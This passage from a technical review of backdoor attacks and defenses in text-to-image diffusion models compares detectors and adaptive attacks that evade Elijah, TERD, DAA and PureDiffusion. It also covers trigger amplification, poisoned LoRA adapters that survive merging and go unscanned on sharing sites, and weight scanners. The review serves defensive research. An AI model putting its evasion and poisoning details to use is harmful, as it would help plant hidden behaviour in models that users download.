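| SDXL | BadT2I | NDDL | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| SDXL | EvilEdit | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.556 | 0.653 |
| SDXL | EvilEdit | NDDL | 0.964 | 0.987 |
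| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | BadT2I, one-character trigger | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.505 | 0.830 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Rickrolling | NDDL | 0.825 | 0.927 |
| PixArt-α | Not named | NDDL | 0.870 | 0.917 |

The groups' results for BadT2I on SDXL roughly agree, but on EvilEdit, NaviT2I performs close to chance in one test and nearly perfectly in the other.

The last three models use transformers instead of U-Nets. NaviT2I's very different scores on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 may be due more to the attacks than to the models. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, so the denoiser receives abnormal vectors from the start, while BadT2I puts the backdoor in the denoiser.

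These comparisons don't include FLUX, although Braun and colleagues used it in their tests of concept erasure. They also leave out video generators, which *BackdoorDM* lists as future work, and autoregressive image generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes text. Autoregressive models usually have no denoising steps, so methods such as TNC-Detect and NDDL would need a different signal. UFID and BlackMirror need only prompts and pictures, so they could run on these models unchanged, though they might not work as well.

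### What a flag means when triggers are rare

Most of these tests use about as many triggered prompts as clean ones, but in a real service nearly every prompt would be clean. Suppose again that one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, and that a detector catches 95 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a balanced test, 95 percent of its flags would be correct. In a service, it would average 0.95 correct flags and 500 false ones per 10,000 prompts, so only about 1 flag in 527 would be correct.

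The next table repeats the calculation with the average rates that Li and colleagues measured for the BlackMirror paper.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags for each real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 84.8% | 9.3% | About 1,100 |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | About 1,600 |
| UFID | 79.6% | 48.8% | About 6,100 |
| T2IShield | 43.2% | 45.3% | About 10,500 |

BlackMirror has the best F1 score of the four, but NaviT2I raises fewer false alarms, so its flags are more often correct. T2IShield does slightly worse than picking prompts at random, which would find one trigger in every 10,000 prompts.

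A detector with a 95 percent detection rate could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 clean prompts if half of its flags are to be real. The published comparisons are too small to confirm such a low rate. The largest, the NDDL test, used 1,000 clean prompts per attack. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 30 false flags for each real one. Confirming the lower rate would take more than 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm. At the 1.2 seconds per prompt that Zhai and colleagues measured for NaviT2I, this test would take between ten and eleven hours on one graphics card.

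## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

The attackers in most of these tests did nothing to avoid the defense. A real attacker can read the defenders' papers, run their code, and change a backdoor until the defense misses it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. The Elijah, TERD and DAA papers each tested one against their own method, and all three concluded that hiding a backdoor also damages it.

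### Hiding the shift from Elijah

Elijah searches for a trigger by looking for a shift in the network's output at the first denoising step, $T$. An and colleagues tried two ways to hide this shift. In the first, the attacker added Elijah's repair loss to the backdoor training. In the second, the attacker trained step $T$ only on clean examples and introduced the shift one step later. Neither produced a working backdoor. An and colleagues had expected the first to fail because the two losses conflict, and they think the second failed because the later steps rely on a shift that step $T$ no longer provides.

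They report no success rates, so the backdoors may have failed every time or only most of the time. Their reasoning also doesn't cover TrojDiff, whose training requires no output shift.

The explanation for the second failure is hard to reconcile with how little one sampling step changes the image. With the usual 1,000 steps, the sampler subtracts 0.02 times the predicted noise at step $T$ and divides the result by 0.99. The trigger leaves this step at a strength of 1.00 if the predicted noise contains BadDiffusion's normal shift of half the trigger, and at 1.01 if the shift is missing. A 1 percent error probably wouldn't stop a backdoor, since An and colleagues found that backdoors also respond to patterns that look quite different from their triggers. Perhaps clean training at step $T$ also weakened the shift at neighboring steps, because the same network handles every step.

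### Making the trigger fainter

Mo and colleagues tested TERD by multiplying the attacker's trigger by a factor between 0 and 1. TERD detected backdoors less well only when the factor was very small, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff. At factors that small, the backdoor also badly damaged the model's ordinary images, and Mo and colleagues argue that anyone inspecting these images would notice.

The scattered trigger from the noise-screening example shows why this happens. The table gives the distance between the average clean sample and the average triggered sample along the trigger's direction, in standard deviations of the noise. It also gives the share of clean samples that fall on the triggered side of the midpoint, and the mean divergence that TERD would compute if it recovered the trigger exactly.

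| Trigger strength | Distance | Clean samples past the midpoint | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | Less than one in a billion | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 6% | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 27% | 0.0002 |

A backdoored network receives the same noise as a filter, so it can't separate triggered samples from clean ones better than the best possible filter. When the trigger has a tenth of its original strength, the network must either miss many triggered samples or produce the target from many clean ones. No attacker can avoid this mathematical limit if the trigger only shifts the noise by a fixed pattern.

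However, the limit applies to a filter that is given the trigger, and a defender has to find it first. With the trigger at half strength, the network could still separate the groups with about one error in 800. The whole trigger would then have a Euclidean length of 6.1, while TERD's recovered BadDiffusion triggers differed from the real ones by 20.7 on average. A trigger can therefore be too faint for the defender's search to find but still strong enough for the network to detect. Results from scaled-down standard triggers are weak evidence about triggers designed for that range.

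### Changing the attention that DAA measures

DAA detects triggered prompts by how attention to the end-of-text token changes during generation. The DAA paper compares the ordinary EvilEdit attack with a version modified to leave that token out of the edit. The AUROC calculation counts only prompts that produced the backdoor target.

| Attack | ASR | FID | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
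| Ordinary EvilEdit | 80% | 18.8 | 0.7855 | 0.8595 |
| Adaptive EvilEdit | 56% | 18.6 | 0.7425 | 0.8283 |

Adapting EvilEdit to evade DAA-S lowered its success rate by 24 percentage points for a small gain in stealth, and the attacker would have done better to leave it unmodified. Suppose the defender sets DAA-S to flag 5 percent of clean prompts, and the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions of equal width. DAA-S would then miss about 55 percent of the ordinary attack's successes and 62 percent of the adaptive attack's. Out of 100 triggered prompts, the ordinary attack would produce about 44 undetected target images and the adaptive attack about 35.

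DAA-S does less well by the same estimate, since it would miss more than half of the ordinary attack's successes even before the attacker adapts. The adaptive attack didn't reduce image quality either (the original model's FID was 19.1), so checking ordinary images would not have exposed this backdoor, though it might have exposed TERD's faint triggers.

### Attacking one test at a time

PureDiffusion flags a model if the trigger it recovers makes the generated images too similar to one another or differs too much from ordinary noise. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* tests an attack against each check. The first attack used backdoors with three targets, which often got past the image similarity check. The second limited the trigger's size so that triggered inputs resembled ordinary noise.

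The trigger test caught only 24 percent of the models with these faint triggers, but the image comparison caught 97 percent, as did the two tests together. The images were still suspiciously alike, so the backdoors evidently still worked. Truong and Le did not measure the quality of ordinary images, so these models may have had the damage that Mo and colleagues describe.

The false alarm rates are inconsistent in the same way as in the three-target experiment: 1.8 percent for the image comparison, 7.1 percent for the trigger test and 0.8 percent for both together. The results also cover the two attacks only separately, but an informed attacker would try to get past both tests at once.

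### Why a defender's own test is weak evidence

A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence about a defense than a successful one, because the attack itself may have been poor. Defenders have little reason to keep improving an attack that would undermine their own paper. An and colleagues tried two variations, Mo and colleagues adjusted one number, and the DAA paper modified one existing attack.

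Attackers can make many attempts and use only the best one. Suppose each reasonable variation of an attack has a 10 percent chance of evading a defense. Two independent attempts would both fail 81 percent of the time, and the defender might conclude that the defense is robust. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have a 96 percent chance of at least one success.

It also matters whether the attacker's training worked properly. If a backdoor fails after the attacker adds an evasion term, the term may conflict with the backdoor, or its weight may be too high. Trying several weights, including zero, would help distinguish these explanations. An and colleagues report no such comparison.

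Some 2026 detectors have even less evidence of this kind. Li and colleagues say their detector, SET, performs well in "adaptive settings", but none of their main experiments includes an attack designed to evade it. Their theorem doesn't show that SET would withstand such an attack, because it assumes that clean and triggered prompts respond differently to attention scaling.

Their own two-token example shows that the difference isn't guaranteed. If the tokens have attention weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, scores $a$ and $b$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output changes with the scaling factor at the rate

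$$p_1p_2(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

A score gap of 1 and a value gap of 1 give a rate of 0.197. A score gap of 2 and a value gap of 0.94 give almost the same rate, although the attention weights are very different. SET combines responses from many layers and uses large scaling factors, so such a match is much less likely to occur by chance, but an attacker could train for it.

### What attacks built for stealth achieved

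Elijah's search failed to recover a working trigger when Han and colleagues used near-invisible noise triggers, so its repair left the attack as effective as before. Rewording a prompt does not reliably remove triggers defined by meaning, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues studied. *Awakening the Hydra* concerns models with many backdoors, where a repair based on one recovered trigger may leave the others in place.

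IBA challenges the assumption that a prompt trigger leaves obvious traces in the attention maps. The four researchers who developed this attack also developed T2IShield and DAA, so they knew the defenses well. Li and colleagues compared seven detectors on IBA and on four attacks with more explicit triggers. The first column of numbers averages the results for those four attacks.

| Detector | AUROC, other attacks | AUROC, IBA | Accuracy, IBA |
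|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 0.70 | 0.41 | 40% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 0.85 | 0.06 | 49% |
| DAA-I | 0.81 | 0.72 | 47% |
| DAA-S | 0.88 | 0.78 | 49% |
| NaviT2I | 0.93 | 0.55 | 52% |
| UFID | 0.54 | 0.14 | 50% |
| SET | 0.96 | 0.93 | 65% |

At the thresholds used in this test, none of the six older detectors did noticeably better than guessing on IBA. The DAA paper had reported much clearer signals in its own test, so the results differ on how much of the evidence IBA removes.

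SET did better, but IBA was not designed to evade it. The result shows that SET can detect a backdoor built to avoid other kinds of evidence, but not how SET would perform if an attacker trained against it.

An attacker may not need a hidden trigger. Truong and Le's more difficult triggers, such as a large stop sign, made TERD miss most BadDiffusion backdoors. An attacker who can run the defense can test several ordinary pictures before choosing one as the trigger. PureDiffusion did much better, but it was also weak in some cases. When the trigger was a warning sign and the target was a cat in a score-based model, its recovered trigger produced the cat only 56 percent of the time.

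The poisoning rate may matter too. Mo and colleagues report that TERD made no errors when attackers poisoned between 2 and 20 percent of the training data. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD both recovered a small stop sign trigger poorly at a poisoning rate of about 10 percent. These results can both be right, because TERD can flag a model if the recovered pattern differs enough from zero, while Truong and Le measured whether the pattern could activate the backdoor.

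### Does hiding a backdoor make it weaker?

Defenders report different drawbacks to hiding a backdoor. An and colleagues report that the backdoor stopped working altogether, Mo and colleagues found damage to ordinary images, and DAA's developers found a lower success rate. The *BackdoorDM* benchmark offers some independent support. InviBackdoor, which uses a hard-to-see trigger, resisted repair by Elijah, but its model produced much worse ordinary images than BadDiffusion's, and its triggered images matched the target less closely.

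Han and colleagues' attack clearly avoids the trade-off, at least against Elijah, because it kept its full success rate. IBA also appears to avoid most of the trade-off. Li and colleagues describe its success rate as high, although their experiments measure only detection. The large stop sign trigger avoids the trade-off entirely because it makes TERD's search fail without being hidden.

These results make more sense if we separate the signals a backdoor needs from those it only tends to produce. A noise trigger has to change the input enough for the network to recognize it, so the backdoor must work less well if an attacker makes that change too small. But a backdoor doesn't need to shift the output by exactly half the trigger, generate nearly identical images, or produce attention maps that all resemble one another. Those were features of particular attacks, and later attackers could change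 them.

The same reasoning applies to prompt triggers. The model has to process a triggered prompt differently at some point, or it couldn't produce a different image. But that difference doesn't have to appear in the end-of-text token or at the first denoising step. DAA's adaptive test shows that one way of changing the end token's attention had significant drawbacks for the attacker, but other ways may have smaller ones.

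### When a trigger search helps the attacker

A good trigger search can also strengthen an attack. Truong and Le found that PureDiffusion's search could improve a known trigger after the attacker had inserted the backdoor. They call this backdoor amplification and tested it on models given 5 to 100 passes of backdoor training.

With the original triggers, the attack's success rate was only about 90 percent after 100 training passes. It matched that rate after 5 passes with the optimized triggers and reached 100 percent after 20. Optimizing the triggers is much faster than training, so an attacker could avoid most of the computation. Optimization also distorts the trigger's appearance, which may make it harder for a person to recognize.

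This weakens the defenders' argument that stealth makes a backdoor less effective. A backdoor that seems weak with its original trigger may work well with a better one, so testing only the original trigger can exaggerate that loss. Truong and Le measured the improved triggers' success rate but did not report whether other defenses detected them more or less often.

A trigger search can also help people other than the original attacker, since anyone with a backdoored model's weights could recover a working trigger and use it. Defenders who publish a recovered trigger should consider whether others are still running the model. This risk is hardly a reason to avoid trigger searches, because attackers can run them whether or not defenders do.

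### What a fair adaptive test would require

A fair test would give the attacker the complete defense, including its code, thresholds and any detector trained on clean examples. The attacker should have time to tune the backdoor against it, preferably as much as the defenders spent designing their method. A separate team would have more reason than the defenders to keep trying to break the defense, and a reward for success would help.

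The testers should first confirm that the attack works without any attempt at evasion. They could then increase the pressure to evade the defense in small steps, recording the attack's success rate, ordinary image quality and detection rate each time. This would show whether a useful backdoor remains at any level of stealth, which testing one very faint trigger or seeing one training run fail can't show.

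The most useful single measure of a prompt detector would be the share of triggered prompts that evade it and still produce the backdoor target. The defender should fix the false alarm rate in advance, because a detector can have a high AUROC and still have a badly placed threshold. Testers should also search repaired models for new triggers.

The attacks also need to vary. The team should try triggers without a fixed shift against a defense that looks for one, and should attack both tests in a defense that combines two. It should publish its failed attempts along with the successful ones. Even if 20 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent per attempt, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

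## Backdoors in models and adapters that people download

Most of the tests so far used complete models. People who generate images at home usually download a complete text-to-image model, called a checkpoint, and add small files called LoRA adapters. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

Training adjusts only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the user sets the strength $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1. A 320-by-768 matrix has 245,760 entries, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 8,704 numbers, so an adapter is often between 2 and 200 megabytes.

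Most adapters add a character or an artistic style, which the user calls up by putting an advertised word in the prompt. Sharing sites call this a "trigger word", the same term used for backdoors. This report calls it an "activation word" because it isn't hidden.

### How adapters spread

In *Beyond LoRA*, a Hugging Face blog post, Bossan, Paul and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 image-generation checkpoints on another site and found that 7,111 were LoRAs. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the sharing site Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs per month. That number comes from an undated page by Runpod, which rents graphics cards to Civitai and quotes one of its engineers. The number counts adapters trained in a single month, and their makers may have published only some of them.

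Download figures are less certain. Lyu, Xu and colleagues write in *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) that a single adapter commonly reaches hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, but they give no source. Chen and colleagues say something similar about the most popular adapters.

Users also move adapters to other base models, or combine several and upload the result. Chen and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonLoRA, to keep working after these changes. It can make an ordinary word such as "sportswear" add a brand's logo to the picture. It can also let users with a secret key generate content that the platform prohibits. On Civitai's generation service, attacks that insert logos or phishing links succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of images on three base models they weren't trained on. Both still succeeded every time after up to five merges with other adapters.

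The merging result probably depends on adding the adapters at full strength. Four rounds of equal averaging would leave the poisoned adapter at a sixteenth of its strength, and with one of the paper's adapters, the attack almost stopped working at half strength. Lyu and colleagues stacked as many as four adapters from their own attack, MasqLoRA. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8 to 91.6 percent for backdoors that replace an object, and from 81 to 66 percent for those hidden in style adapters.

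Both groups found that simpler attacks mostly failed on adapters. Lyu and colleagues had a success rate of about 5 percent when they trained on poisoned images in the usual way, and none of the older methods that Chen and colleagues adapted reached 8 percent. Putting a working backdoor in an adapter therefore seems to take some skill or a lot of training data.

### What the platforms scan for

Platforms mainly look for malicious code. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the site scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. It also runs a separate pickle scan and uses outside scanners. One outside scanner looks for pickle and similar exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page,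 and another flags models that execute code while loading, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

Civitai's developer documentation describes a similar malware scan, *ModelClamScan*. Arc en Ciel, a smaller site, says on its trust page that all the model files it currently delivers use formats other than pickle, mostly safetensors, which stores weights without executable code.

These checks protect the user's computer, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find. A file hash doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the file is the one someone uploaded. Chen and colleagues report that Civitai and its Chinese counterpart Liblib check preview images and look for reposted files but don't inspect weights, and that neither site flagged the poisoned adapters the researchers uploaded privately. Both sites acknowledged the report but gave no details of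 any planned fix.

### No documented case in these studies

None of these 2026 papers reports that anyone has found a backdoored image generator in circulation. The researchers themselves made all the backdoored adapters they tested.

A lack of reported backdoors is weak evidence that they are rare, since the platforms don't look for them. Only people who know a secret key would see its effect, and users might take an unexpected logo for a quirk of the model. But successful laboratory attacks don't show that anyone is using them in practice.

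The largest test on public adapters doesn't show whether any of them contain backdoors. For *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 840 popular LoRAs from sharing sites and treated them all as benign. Their scanner flagged 92 of them (10.95 percent), which they counted as false alarms. They describe no check for hidden behavior in those 92, so they would have counted any real backdoor among them as a false alarm too. Even if all 840 were clean, up to about 0.4 percent of similar adapters could contain backdoors, at the 95 percent confidence level.

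### Scanning an adapter before anyone uses it

Most prompt detectors need a triggered prompt, which someone checking a new adapter doesn't have. TokenScanner instead tests every token in the text encoder's vocabulary. During backdoor training, each example that contains the trigger pushes the adapter's weights in a similar direction, so the adapter ends up responding strongly to that token. For each token $w$, the program computes

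$$S(w)=\operatorname{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K h\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_V h\rVert\big)$$

Here $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the adapter's corrections to the key and value matrices, and $h$ is the token's vector in a short phrase such as "a photo of" followed by the token. The median covers four such phrases and all the cross-attention layers. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the program measures how far that change moves each token's vector.

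The program then divides the sum of the five highest denoiser scores by the sum of the twenty highest. If all twenty are equal, the ratio is 0.25. If the top five score 10 and the other fifteen score 1, it is 0.77. TokenScanner compares this ratio with those of benign adapters and flags roughly the most suspicious tenth. It can detect a long trigger without searching through combinations of tokens, because individual tokens from the trigger can stand out.

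Liu and Zhang tested 120 backdoored adapters of each of seven kinds. They also tested two prompt detectors, GrainPS and NaviT2I, on prompts containing the real triggers. The table shows the percentage that each method caught.

| Backdoored adapter | GrainPS | NaviT2I | TokenScanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | 94 | 97 | 100 |
| MasqLoRA, style | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| PoisonLoRA, common word | 3 | 2 | 96 |
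| PoisonLoRA, secret key | 28 | 42 | 100 |
| VillanDiffusion | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| Rickrolling, one attribute | 63 | 92 | 100 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| False alarms on public adapters | 18 | 26 | 11 |

TokenScanner took 0.4 seconds to scan an adapter that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds if it had to scan the text encoder too, not counting the time to load the model. Its top five candidates included part of the trigger in 99 percent of cases, so an auditor can generate a few pictures with each candidate to see its effect.

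The scanner's default settings may not suit other models. The scanner did well on two newer generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, except with the trigger "pass=9071", which raised the scores of more than 900 neighboring tokens. Detection recovered when Liu and Zhang compared the top 1,000 tokens instead of the top five, but a defender wouldn't know to make that change.

Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector that learns to classify adapters from their weights. They trained it on 200 benign and 200 poisoned adapters. At its best, it was 84 percent accurate on familiar backdoor targets and 78 percent on new ones. In those tests it caught every poisoned adapter, but its false alarm rate rose from 32 percent with familiar targets to 44 percent with new ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably evade the detector by using a new target, but the drop in accuracy came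 from false alarms rather than missed backdoors.

A similar approach worked better on language models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarize each adapter in 20 numbers and report 100 percent accuracy on three model families. They did not test image adapters, and their detector also needs poisoned examples for training.

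Lyu and colleagues suggest comparing the vectors of related phrases before and after loading an adapter. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar vectors, but their backdoor made them much less similar. They demonstrated this on an example and did not measure detection or false alarm rates.

### Merging models without passing on a backdoor

A merged model can inherit a backdoor from any of its sources. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, try to prevent this when the defender doesn't know which source is backdoored, if any. The method requires a trusted reference model from which all the sources descend. An ordinary merge adds a weighted share of each source's changes to that reference. DiffSafeMerge reduces the suspicious shares in four steps:

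1. It disturbs the noise in a few clean images with extra noise, patches, overlays or textures, and repeats this at three noise levels and three mixing ratios.
2. For each source and each block of the U-Net, it compares the merged model's predictions with and without that source's changes.
3. It gives a block a high risk score if the disturbance strongly amplifies the block's effect in a consistent direction across mixing ratios. The score is lower if removing the block would harm ordinary denoising.
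4. It shrinks the risky blocks as far as possible while keeping the loss on clean images within 2 percent of the ordinary merge's loss.

If a source's intended share is $\alpha_i$ and the risk score of its block $g$ is $a_{i,g}$, the new share is

$$c_{i,g}=\alpha_i(1-\eta\,a_{i,g})$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall strength. At full strength, a block with an intended share of 0.5 and a risk of 0.8 keeps a share of 0.1. The method doesn't give the missing 0.4 to the other source, which might also have a backdoor. A cap limits the total change in each block.

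Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of small DDPMs trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA-HQ, weighting the two models equally. One or both models in each pair had a backdoor. The attacks were BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion, UIBDiffusion and BadMerging, the last of which is designed to survive merging. Plain averaging reduced the attack success rate to zero in 10 of the 14 cases and to 0.2 percent in another, but left it at 48 to 100 percent in the other three, which all used BadMerging. With DiffSafeMerge, the merged models produced no target images in any of the 14 cases, over three random seeds.

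The method is probably less useful than those numbers make it look. In the two CIFAR-10 cases where BadMerging survived plain averaging, the merged models had an FID of about 430, compared with 50 for a merge of two clean models. Anyone looking at the ordinary images from these models would notice that something was wrong. The next table gives results for one of these cases, which Zhang and colleagues also used to tune the method.

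| Method | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 435 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0% | 57 |
| Same reduction for every block | 0% | 52 |
| Reduction of randomly chosen blocks | 0% | 56–95 |
| Trusted reference alone | 0% | 52 |
| DiffSafeMerge with 16 clean images instead of 8 | 100% | 131 |

The risk scores did no better here than shrinking everything equally. The failure with 16 images is more worrying, because a defender would expect more clean data to help.

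Image quality was also poor on CelebA-HQ, where the average FID was 164. In one VillanDiffusion case, plain averaging had already disabled the backdoor, and DiffSafeMerge raised the FID from 248 to 340. The 2 percent limit on the clean loss evidently doesn't guarantee good image quality.

How users combine models also affects whether backdoors survive. One comparison method, modeled on MaxFusion, keeps both models and combines their predictions during generation. When both CIFAR-10 models had backdoors, 93 to 100 percent of triggered samples still matched one of the targets, even for attacks that plain averaging had almost eliminated. Zhang and colleagues did not test LoRAs or text-to-image models, so DiffSafeMerge isn't yet a proven defense for the mixtures people share on Civitai.

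### Which defense suits whom

A sharing platform could add a weight scan such as TokenScanner to its malware scan. Scanning all 868,069 adapters from the month Civitai reported would take between about 100 and 820 hours on one graphics card, so two cards could keep up. The false alarms would be harder to handle. At the measured rate, the scan would wrongly flag about 95,000 adapters. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, that would be about 113 false alarms for each correct one.

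The platform could generate four pictures for each of the five candidate words, about 1.9 million in total. That is fewer than the 2.6 million preview images that Runpod says it already generates each month. People or another model would still have to judge whether the pictures were suspicious. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording which models went into each merge. This would help a platform trace copies of a poisoned adapter.

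A company that hosts a model can check prompts as they arrive. Liu and Zhang adapted their scanner for this by subtracting a clean base model's weights from the suspect model's and scoring only the tokens in each prompt. Across 15 attack settings, it caught 96 percent of triggered prompts with a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent and took less than a millisecond per prompt. It caught 99.6 percent of EvilEdit's triggers, compared with 32 percent for NaviT2I in the same test.

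It was weaker on MasqLoRA, catching 69 percent of triggers for objects and 76 percent for styles, because the adapters' legitimate activation words also produced strong responses. Heavy fine-tuning on a company's own data might cause a similar problem. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, the company would still get about 380 false alarms for each trigger it caught. The company could run flagged prompts on the clean base model instead of refusing them, though users would then lose the adapter's style. A confirmed trigger would justify repairing the model.

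For a user with one graphics card, the simplest precautions are to choose safetensors files and get the base model from its original publisher. The software should also come from a trusted source. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that tampers with the software's random number generator and leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting the weights cannot detect it.

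TokenScanner is fast enough for a home computer, but it needs a set of benign adapters for comparison, so most users would depend on someone else to publish the thresholds. Without those, a user can still rank the tokens and try the top few in ordinary prompts. The advertised activation word may well be among them, but an unrelated word that completely changes the picture would be a good reason to delete the adapter.
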